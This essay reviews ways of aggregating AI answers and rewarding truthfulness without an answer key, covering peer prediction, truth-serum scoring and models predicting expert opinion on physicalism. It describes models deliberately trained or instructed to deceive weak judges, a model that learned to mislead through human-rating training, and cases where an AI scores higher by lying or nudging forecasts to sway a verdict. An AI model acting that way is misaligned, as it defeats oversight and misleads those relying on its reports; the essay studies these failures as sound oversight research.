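They also prove that, if mistakes are independent, the correct answer's expected lead is largest under the inverse rule, smaller under majority voting and smallest under the ordinary rule. A larger expected lead doesn't always mean more correct verdicts. If all the models were equally accurate, the three rules would agree on every yes-or-no question, even though their expected leads would still differ. In a simulation of four models with accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the rules with larger expected leads were also more accurate. The inverse rule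 was right on 90.5% of two-answer questions, majority voting on 85.1% and the ordinary rule on 79.9%.

The gains on real questions were smaller. These are the results for a panel of GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4.

| Task | Best single model | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular answer | Inverse rule | Optimal Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two chatbot responses | 73.1% | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.3% | 73.7% |
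| Multiple-choice exam questions | 91.0% | 89.3% | 88.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% |
| Predicting whether a mother will listen to a health message | 85.3% | 85.2% | 84.6% | 85.8% | 85.8% |

Ai and colleagues repeated the comparison with 16 panels that mixed stronger and weaker models. Optimal Weight (with estimated accuracies) and the inverse rule beat the majority in nearly all cases. The ordinary surprisingly popular rule did worse than the majority with all 16 panels on the exam questions and with 12 of 16 on the health messages. But it did better with 15 of 16 on the chatbot responses, by 1.5 points on average, which the theory didn't predict.

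One reason may be that weaker models often choose an option because of its position. On the health questions, GPT-3.5 chose option A 76% of the time, and a small Qwen model chose it 21% of the time. Both surprisingly popular rules partly correct for this bias, because they subtract votes that option A would get on any question. If this is the reason, the ordinary rule succeeded on the chatbot responses by removing a predictable bias, much as it did with the art panels' reluctance to call anything expensive.

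### When a panel of models can beat a simple vote

The results of the three studies can be reconciled. Ai and colleagues prove that no rule can beat the majority vote when all voters are equally accurate and their mistakes are independent. Repeated answers from one model roughly meet these conditions, so Denisov-Blanch and colleagues had little chance of finding a better rule for them. Combining different models leaves more room for improvement because some are more accurate than others.

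But the improvement came from learning which models to trust, which took thousands of questions, and not from finding an informed minority on a particular question. Liu found no benefit from using the surprisingly popular rule to look for such a minority, and neither did Denisov-Blanch and colleagues.

Weighting also helps little when models share a mistake. At least two of the four strong models chose the same wrong option on 13,886 of the 109,820 exam questions. On those questions, majority voting was right 17% of the time, the inverse rule 19% and Optimal Weight 25%. Optimal Weight's gain over majority voting is larger here than on the full set, but the method still got three-quarters of these questions wrong.

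For a question in ethics, the organiser could use weights estimated from exams, but this assumes that a model's accuracy on exams carries over to ethics. If he instead estimated the weights from how often the models agreed about ethics, a model could get a high weight by repeating the most common views in the training text.

### Scoring an answer by how well it predicts other answers

A company that trains a language model needs to reward good answers and often uses another model as a judge. This is a problem when the model in training is more capable than the judge and can mislead it. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction instead of asking a judge which answer is best.

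Several models, called participants, answer the same question. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant was to give the answer it gave. The expert then reads a second participant's answer and makes the estimate again. The second participant's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one.

For example, suppose the expert gives Grace's answer a 20% probability. If reading Ruth's answer raises this to 50%, Ruth scores ln(0.5/0.2), or +0.92. If reading Eve's answer instead lowers it from 20% to 10%, Eve scores ln(0.1/0.2), or −0.69. Each participant's total is the sum of their scores from all such comparisons.

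This resembles the method of Miller and colleagues, except that the organiser doesn't have to know how the answers are related. The expert infers this relationship from the text, using a few earlier questions and the participants' answers to them. In the experiments, an answer typically contained 300 to 1,000 words of reasoning, and the expert calculated the probability of the whole text.

Qiu and colleagues expect better answers to score higher because a participant that understands a problem can reveal a lot about how others will answer it, including the mistakes they will make. An uninformed answer reveals much less about a well-informed one.

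Under their first theorem, honesty is an equilibrium if all the models share a common prior, and no other equilibrium gives a higher average score. A model is honest if it gives the answer it arrived at, whether or not that answer is true. If every model had learned the same falsehood, they could all honestly repeat it and still score highly.

A second theorem allows the models to have different priors, as long as the differences are limited and there are enough participants and experts. Suppose no answer changes the probability of another by more than a factor of 2.7, and no two models' priors for an answer differ by more than that factor. For a question with four possible answers, the theorem then requires about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts to ensure, with 95% probability, that lying gains at most 0.1 on average. Smaller groups may work in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover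 the training experiment, which used four participants and one expert.

### Repairing a model trained to deceive

For that experiment, Qiu and colleagues took Llama 3.1 8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), and trained it on deceptive answers. They then tried to reverse the damage with peer prediction. Four copies of the original model, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from 85 subjects. The expert was a model with only 135 million parameters. For each question, the researchers trained the damaged model to prefer the highest-scoring answer over the lowest-scoring one. They used the answer key only to measure the results.

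Before any of this training, the model was right 50.8% of the time.

| Length of deceptive training | Accuracy after deceptive training | Accuracy after peer-prediction training | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 steps | 43.1% | 47.7% | 60% |
| 5,000 steps | 37.5% | 44.1% | 50% |
| 7,000 steps | 34.2% | 43.2% | 54% |

Training with the tiny expert worked better than training with answers preferred by a conventional judge, even one with 7 billion parameters. The expert's predictions were useful even though it couldn't have answered most of these questions itself.

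However, the model never regained its original accuracy, and the training may only have restored its tendency to give answers it could already produce. Qiu and colleagues note that peer-prediction training seems to have little effect on undamaged models. This is encouraging if the aim is to keep a model honest, but it gives little reason to expect the method to improve a model's judgment.

### Why a weaker expert can work better

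The researchers also tested whether the scores could identify deceptive participants. They gave copies of the same model different instructions, some honest and some deceptive, and varied the size of the expert. A conventional judge did worse than random guessing when the participants were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction detected deception better as the size gap grew, and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert.

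They explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A juror who can work out the answer alone hardly needs a witness. A juror who can't has to rely on the witness, so an honest witness helps her much more and a dishonest one does more damage. This increases the difference between the two witnesses' scores, which makes the dishonest witness easier to identify.

The trend isn't uniform. When a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters judged participants with 7 billion, the honest participant scored higher on only 44% of questions, worse than chance. When a Qwen expert with 7 billion parameters judged participants with 1.5 billion, the honest one scored higher 81% of the time, although the expert was the larger model. The type of model and the wording of its answers may matter as well as the difference in size.

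To check whether the scores just reward answers that resemble the majority's, Qiu and colleagues repeated the tests with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants, and with participants from different model families. The effect of the size gap remained. It also appeared with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human ratings, without being told to.

The method is still vulnerable when deceivers are common. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive participants scored higher than honest ones once they made up half the group. With a smaller, 360-million-parameter expert, honest participants still scored higher when the group was evenly split, but the results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. The theorems don't rule this out, because they cover only the case where one participant lies and the rest are honest.

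### Honest answers and correct answers

A participant told to be honest can still give a wrong answer, so Qiu and colleagues also compared each answer's score with the answer key. The figures are correlations, so 0 means no relation and a negative number means wrong answers tended to score higher.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Conventional judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
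| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With small models, peer prediction was better than a judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the largest judge did better than any peer-prediction expert, and the two largest experts gave wrong answers slightly higher scores than right ones. If participants were honest, an organiser with a 7-billion-parameter judge would have done better to use the judge.

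The researchers argue that these correlations are low partly because an answer is either right or wrong, while the score can take any value. This can't fully explain the low correlations, because a normally distributed score that perfectly separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers would still have a correlation of about 0.8 with correctness.

The correlation between average score and average accuracy by subject was stronger, at 0.50. Models tended to score higher in subjects where they were more accurate, but this doesn't show that the score can pick out the right answer to a particular question, which is what an organiser without an answer key would need.

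The results by subject are also discouraging for philosophy. The correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but only 0.02 in the humanities. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models' priors may differ less in science and mathematics, which would fit the theory better. Another possible reason is that a correct calculation constrains every later step, so one correct calculation helps to predict another, whereas two good essays on free will may have little in common.

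### Rewarding consistency

Wen and colleagues proposed adapting peer prediction to a single model by measuring how well a second model can predict the first model's answer to one question from its answers to others. They call this mutual predictability. They reason that true beliefs should fit together, so a consistent set of answers is more likely to be correct.

Wen and colleagues used yes-or-no questions. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* extends the measure to free text and reports a strong correlation with models' ratings on LMArena, a website where people compare chatbot answers. Those ratings measure which answers people prefer, and the preferred answers aren't always true.

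The same work casts some doubt on the juror explanation. When the predicting model had been trained to follow instructions, larger versions gave results that matched the ratings less well, much as Qiu and colleagues found that larger experts were often worse. But among models trained only to predict text, larger ones did better. Qiu and colleagues used experts trained to follow instructions, so their finding might depend partly on that training. Comparing the two studies can't settle the question, because they measured different things.

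Answers can be consistent with each other and still be false. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* describes a hypothetical chatbot in 1543, trained on church texts, that rejects the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun. Its answers about astronomy, scripture and the authority of the Pope could strongly support each other. Rewarding mutual predictability would not encourage it to give more weight to the astronomers' evidence.

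In the experiments, training a model on one measure of truth-seeking usually didn't improve it on the others, and about half the time the training had no effect or made the model worse on them. One of the few exceptions was on conceptual questions, where training for consistency also made models better at clearing up confusions. This result is the closest to philosophy, but another language model did the grading, and its scores had a correlation of about 0.6 with human ratings. It is unclear whether those scores would stay reliable if developers trained models to maximise them.

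The truth serum can also serve as a training reward. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses it to discourage models from telling users what they want to hear. Each respondent submits its reports and receives a truth-serum score, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can therefore change how the model answers, unlike in Liu's experiment. But a reward for honesty can't correct a mistaken view of ethics that a model has learned from its training text.

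## Asking an AI system to predict expert opinion

Nobody knows for certain whether the mind is entirely physical, as physicalists believe, so an organiser can't reward an AI system for getting the answer right. But he can ask the system to predict what philosophers think, survey them, and see how close the prediction was. There are at least three ways to do this.

| Design | What the system does | What earns a reward | Verdict |
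|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus design | Predicts how philosophers will vote | An accurate prediction | The answer with the most predicted votes |
| Gap design | Predicts how philosophers will vote and what vote they will predict | Two accurate predictions | The answer with more predicted votes than philosophers expect |
| Truth-serum design | Votes and predicts the vote, as one respondent among human philosophers | A surprisingly common answer and an accurate prediction | The system's own vote |

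For a language model, the reward would be a training signal.

### Two systems that disagree about physicalism

Suppose nobody has ever surveyed philosophers about physicalism. Suppose also that 33% of them would reject it if it were false but only 23% if it were true, because bad arguments against it would persuade fewer people than good ones. Philosophers know both percentages and start out thinking physicalism is equally likely to be true or false. By Bayes' rule, those who reject physicalism should expect 29% of philosophers to reject it, and those who accept it should expect 28%. The average prediction is about 28% whether physicalism is true or false.

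Two AI systems have studied the arguments about physicalism. The sceptical system gives physicalism a 10% chance of being true, and the physicalist system gives it 90%. The sceptical system therefore predicts that 32% of philosophers reject physicalism (0.9 × 33% + 0.1 × 23%).

| | Sceptical system | Physicalist system |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted vote against physicalism | 32% | 24% |
| **Verdict of the consensus design** | **Physicalism** | **Physicalism** |
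| Vote against physicalism that philosophers expect | 28% | 28% |
| **Verdict of the gap design** | **Non-physicalism** | **Physicalism** |
| Average information score for voting against physicalism | +0.13 | −0.16 |
| Average information score for voting for physicalism | −0.06 | +0.05 |
| **Verdict of the truth-serum design** | **Non-physicalism** | **Physicalism** |

Under the consensus design, both systems name physicalism. Even if the sceptical system has found an excellent argument, it only affects the size of the majority the system predicts. Under the gap design, the sceptical system can predict that physicalism will win the vote and still support non-physicalism. Under the truth-serum design, both systems score higher by voting for the view they think more likely.

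There is still a good case for the consensus design. Researchers can check the forecast directly by surveying experts, and a system with a foolish theory of the mind will do no harm as long as it correctly predicts the majority view. On most subjects, someone who wants reliable advice is probably better off with the experts' view than with an AI system's unusual one.

Training an AI system to predict philosophers' opinions about the mind teaches it about philosophers rather than about the mind. If physicalism is false and the system has a good reason to think so, it gets no credit for saying so. Reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for matching each other, has the same weakness.

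The organiser could instead ask the system to predict how philosophers would vote after reading its best argument. He could check the prediction by showing them the argument and surveying them again. A new argument would then count if it changed their minds, but this would reward persuasive arguments, which aren't always sound.

### When both numbers come from one system

A system that found the arguments evenly balanced would expect 28% of philosophers to reject physicalism, halfway between 23% and 33%. It would also expect philosophers to predict 28%, so there would be no gap. The sceptical system's gap of 4 points therefore comes entirely from its own judgment of the arguments, and the organiser could have asked for that judgment directly.

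Asking about philosophers instead can fail in another way. If the sceptical system thought that fashion determined philosophers' votes, it would expect the same vote whether physicalism was true or false, so its own opinion of physicalism would have no effect on the gap.

The surprisingly popular rule depends on voters' private signals. In the gap design, no philosopher votes or predicts anything, so no new signals enter.

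The gap could still be informative if the system could predict philosophers' views better than philosophers can. A philosopher knows what her colleagues and some well-known authors think. A language model's training data may include thousands of papers, many by writers who assume physicalism is false without discussing it. Its predictions might reflect that doubts about physicalism are more common than people think. This would be evidence about philosophers' views that philosophers lack, but it would be evidence about the mind only if philosophers are more likely to hold a view when it is true.

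The system doesn't need this skill for physicalism, because the survey results are public. A system that had learned them could report that 68% of philosophers accept physicalism and that they expected 72% to, regardless of how it judged the arguments. The gap design would then repeat the survey's narrow result in favor of non-physicalism.

On a new question, the system would have to estimate both numbers, and fairly small errors could change the verdict. If each estimate is typically off by 8 points and the errors are independent, the estimated gap will typically be off by about 11 points. With a true gap of 4.8 points, as for physicalism, the system would then pick the wrong side about a third of the time.

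A system trying to make a particular answer win could also do so with little loss of score. Raising its forecast of the physicalist vote from 68% to 73%, just above the 72% that philosophers expect, would change the verdict to physicalism and lower the system's average score under the logarithmic rule by only 0.006.

### When the system has read the survey

The truth serum gives a system that has read the survey almost no incentive to be honest, because the system learns hardly anything new about the vote from its own opinion.

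The system also has information about what philosophers predict, which could give it a reason to lie. Suppose a new group votes and predicts as philosophers did in 2009. A vote against physicalism would score about ln(32.4/27.6), or +0.16, and a vote for it about ln(67.6/72.4), or −0.07. The physicalist system would therefore score higher by voting against its own view. These scores are approximate because they use the ordinary average of the predictions instead of the geometric mean.

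Prelec's proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that a respondent's opinion captures all her private evidence. A system that knows the likely votes and predictions has evidence that its opinion doesn't capture. For such a system, the truth-serum design rewards the same answer as the gap design, regardless of what the system thinks about the mind.

In practice, philosophers have seen the survey results too, so both scores would be close to zero and the system would gain almost nothing whether it was honest or lied.

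Even on a question nobody has surveyed, the system might draw different conclusions from its own opinion than a philosopher would from theirs. A philosopher who finds physicalism implausible can reasonably guess that some people with similar training do too. A language model might reject physicalism because of the text it learned from, or because its developer later trained it to give cautious answers about consciousness. An opinion that came from the text might be better evidence of what philosophers think than one person's opinion, since many people wrote the text, but an opinion that came from the developer's training is weak evidence.

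An AI system among philosophers could therefore score higher by lying, as the lay visitor to Prelec's art show could.

### What habits the rewards could teach

A system trained on truth-serum scores might learn to recognise views whose popularity people underestimate, and choose them regardless of the arguments. Which views it favoured would depend on the training questions.

If a developer trained an AI system on the 2009 survey, it would mostly learn to choose the most common answer, because that was usually the surprisingly popular answer too. It might also learn to favour underestimated views such as rationalism and Platonism. On questions about state capitals, it might learn to reject the answer that seems obvious. It could learn any of these habits without getting better at judging arguments.

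The gap design has less of this problem, because it rewards only accurate predictions. But the problem would return if the developer then trained the system to adopt the resulting verdicts as its own opinions.

### Possible repairs

The organiser could invent a new thought experiment that nobody has been surveyed on. The system's own opinion would then be more useful for predicting the vote. However, an AI system can often predict the answers to a new question from the answers to old ones. Physicalists tend to be atheists, for example, and a new puzzle about consciousness would probably split philosophers much as the zombie puzzle does. The system would therefore start with a good idea of the vote, so its incentive to be honest would be weaker than that of someone who had never read a survey.

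The organiser could also collect real votes and predictions from philosophers. This would bring back the private evidence, but the AI system would no longer be needed. As a compromise, he could use real votes and ask the system only what philosophers would have predicted. For example, the 2020 survey of philosophers collected votes but no predictions, so the system could supply the predictions. To check its estimates, he could ask some philosophers who hadn't seen the survey results to predict them.

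Using several AI systems would help only if they had different information, but models from different companies share many mistakes. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared the answers of 105 language models. Even among the 15 with the least predictable answers, only two gave an answer that no other model gave more than 8% of the time. One-word answers are very different from philosophy, but the result suggests that a large panel of models may contain few independent opinions.

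The organiser could give each system a different part of the literature to read, so that each had evidence the others lacked. But one system could read the whole literature, so dividing it wouldn't add to the total evidence.

Long reasoning might give some AI systems information that others lack. If three systems out of ten independently found a flaw in a famous argument for physicalism, and realised how easy it was to miss, they would resemble the people who know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania. But their answers would look the same if all three had made the same mistake.

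Finally, the system could identify itself as an AI in its answer, as Prelec suggested for experts and lay visitors. It would answer "I am an AI system and I reject physicalism", and everyone would predict how common that answer was. But with only one AI system among 200 philosophers, the share could only be 0% or 0.5%, which is useless for scoring, so the organiser would need many AI systems with different opinions. Choice-matching, which pays respondents partly for the accuracy of others who gave the same answer, doesn't solve the problem either, because a system that could identify which side predicted better could give that side's answer.

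### How well models predict experts

Models can already estimate experts' average opinions fairly well. In *Can Machines Philosophize?*, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) used GPT-3.5, an early model, to imitate 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science who had answered a survey about whether science describes reality. Each person had rated their agreement with 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist." The model received a short description of each person and rated the same statements.

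The average ratings of the real and simulated groups differed by 8.4 points out of 100 for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. On some statements the difference was more than 20 points. The model came out before the survey, so it couldn't have memorised the results, but its description of each philosopher included her position in the debate.

Ratings aren't vote shares, so these errors don't translate directly into errors in predicting a vote. But a system that missed vote shares by this much would often get the direction of a small gap wrong.

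The simulated experts also disagreed too little. Their ratings had a standard deviation about 15 points smaller than the real physicists' and 12 points smaller than the real philosophers'. *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* (Shi and Haupt, 2026) found a similar problem when seven models imitated 277 professional philosophers on the 100 questions of the 2020 survey. The models were given details such as each philosopher's specialities and where she had studied. The variance of the real answers was 1.4 to 2.4 times that of the simulated ones.

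The models also exaggerated the differences between specialists and other philosophers. In the full 2020 survey, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than other philosophers to hold an Aristotelian view of practical reason, but in the simulations the average difference was 69 points. Shi and Haupt's comparisons are rough, because the 277 philosophers had answered only 19% of the questions between them.

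The way the models answered may explain some of the missing disagreement. If a model gives every philosopher a 68% chance of accepting physicalism and then reports its best guess for each one, all 277 simulated philosophers will accept it. An organiser who wants to predict the vote should ask for the percentage directly. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites earlier work in which models described the range of opinion in a group better than they simulated its members.

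Its own experiments, on American political surveys, suggest that the problem isn't just a lack of randomness. Making the simulated people's answers noisier didn't make them realistic. Giving each simulated person lasting disagreements with their own party worked better. Training on real answers doesn't necessarily help. When Shi and Haupt trained one model on philosophers' answers, it reproduced the overall pattern of connections between questions better, but gave all the philosophers the same answer on 15 questions.

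Models also match experts less often on questions that divide the experts, such as physicalism. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) asked 15 models to judge 885 statements about economics that a panel of leading economists had already judged. The models answered as experts rather than predicting the panel's vote. They chose the panel's most common answer between 45% and 65% of the time, and did so less often when the economists disagreed more.

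On average, the economists chose the most common answer 52% of the time, and 13 of the 15 models chose it more often than that. A system that chooses the majority answer this often would add little to the truth-serum design, because it would rarely give a minority answer.

The gap design needs a model that can detect when experts' opinions have changed more than the experts realise. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) found that simulated security experts gave much the same answers for every survey year, although real experts' answers had changed. The simulated experts also tended towards moderate, general answers, even when the researchers gave them different backgrounds. A model like this might miss the changes that create a surprise gap.

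It is also unclear whether models repeat what philosophers believe or what people think philosophers believe. In an informal test, *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 all chose physicalism. Four of the five models called aesthetic value subjective, which philosophers had wrongly expected to be the majority view in 2009. But four also chose Platonism, which philosophers had wrongly expected to lose. All five models are now old, and the test gives only one set of answers from each. A larger test with current models could show whether they tend to follow philosophers' actual views or the views people expect philosophers to hold.

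### Judging the reasoning instead of the answer

Another approach is to evaluate how a system reasons, without asking what experts think. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* calls a model truth-seeking if it can use reasoning to challenge the beliefs it absorbed in training. One failure it lists is "parroting common wisdom", which the consensus design would encourage.

Some of its tests need no answer key. One, from He and colleagues, checks for confirmation bias. A model gives a probability, reasons about the question, and then gives a new probability. If the model follows Bayes' rule, the first number should not predict which way the probability will move. If a model usually moves from 70% to 80%, and from 30% to 20%, its reasoning is mostly reinforcing its first answer.

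Models with more of this bias did worse at forecasting and at reviewing academic papers. But a model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score on the test, so a good score doesn't show good judgment.

Another method rewards a model for covering the points that people have made about a question. The researchers list the points in a human-written argument, and the model's score is the share of them it mentions. Adding new points or reaching a different conclusion doesn't lower the score, so a system that rejected physicalism could score well if it covered the main arguments on both sides. This training seemed to make models better at thinking of points but didn't clearly make them better at weighing them.

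The organiser could use these tests alongside a prediction of expert opinion. If a system reported that non-physicalism was underrated, they could check whether it had considered the usual arguments for physicalism and whether its reasoning ever led it to change its mind.

### An experiment with hidden answers

No published study appears to have tested the gap design with human experts, or the truth-serum design with an AI system among human respondents. In the closest experiments, researchers asked language models to predict how other language models would vote.

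A direct test needs questions whose answers the organiser knows but the experts and the AI system can't look up. Unpublished results would be suitable. For example, before replication results are announced, psychologists could judge whether recent studies had replicated. Older questions would be risky because the system might have learned the answers in training.

About 100 experts would vote on each question and predict the vote. Without seeing their responses, the AI system would answer in separate sessions, so that one reply couldn't influence the next. It would say which answer it thought was correct, how the experts would vote, and what vote they would predict. The organiser could then compare five verdicts.

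| Verdict | Votes from | Vote predictions from |
|---|---|---|
| System's own answer | None needed | None needed |
| Consensus design | System's estimate | None needed |
| Gap design | System's estimate | System's estimate |
| Surprisingly popular answer among the experts | Experts | Experts |
| Mixed version | Experts | System's estimate |

The most important comparison is between the gap design and the system's own answer. If the gap only reflects the system's own answer, the two methods will usually be right and wrong on the same questions. If the system has useful information about experts, the gap design should correct some of the system's mistakes.

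To test the truth-serum design, the developer would have to train the system, since promising a language model money is unlikely to work as it does with a person. He could start with four copies of one model. The first would learn to predict the consensus, and the second would learn from truth-serum scores calculated with real experts' votes and predictions. The third would learn from the correct answers to a separate set of questions, to show how much improvement was possible. The fourth would get no extra training.

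All four copies would then answer new questions directly, to show whether the training had improved their judgment or only their ability to predict experts. The developer could also repeat the truth-serum training with a copy that had already seen the experts' votes. If the theory is right, this copy should have less reason to vote honestly.

The test should include many questions on which the underrated answer is wrong. Otherwise, a system could do well just by favouring underrated answers. If the copy trained on truth-serum scores chose the underrated answer equally often whether that answer was right or wrong, it would have learned to favour such answers without getting better at judging them.

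The experiment would also have to be large. Suppose that when two methods disagree, the better one is right 65% of the time. The organiser would need about 85 disagreements for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If the methods disagreed on one question in ten, the experiment would need about 850 questions.

Even a clear success with psychology studies might not carry over to physicalism, because psychologists can learn from experience which kinds of study tend to replicate, whereas philosophers have never found out which theories of the mind are true. Some of the questions should therefore be newly written puzzles in logic or probability that many experts would get wrong but whose answers the organiser can prove. People would have to solve these by reasoning, as they would with physicalism. The puzzles should also be hard enough that the AI system gets some wrong, since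 otherwise neither the gap design nor the truth serum could improve on the system's own answers.
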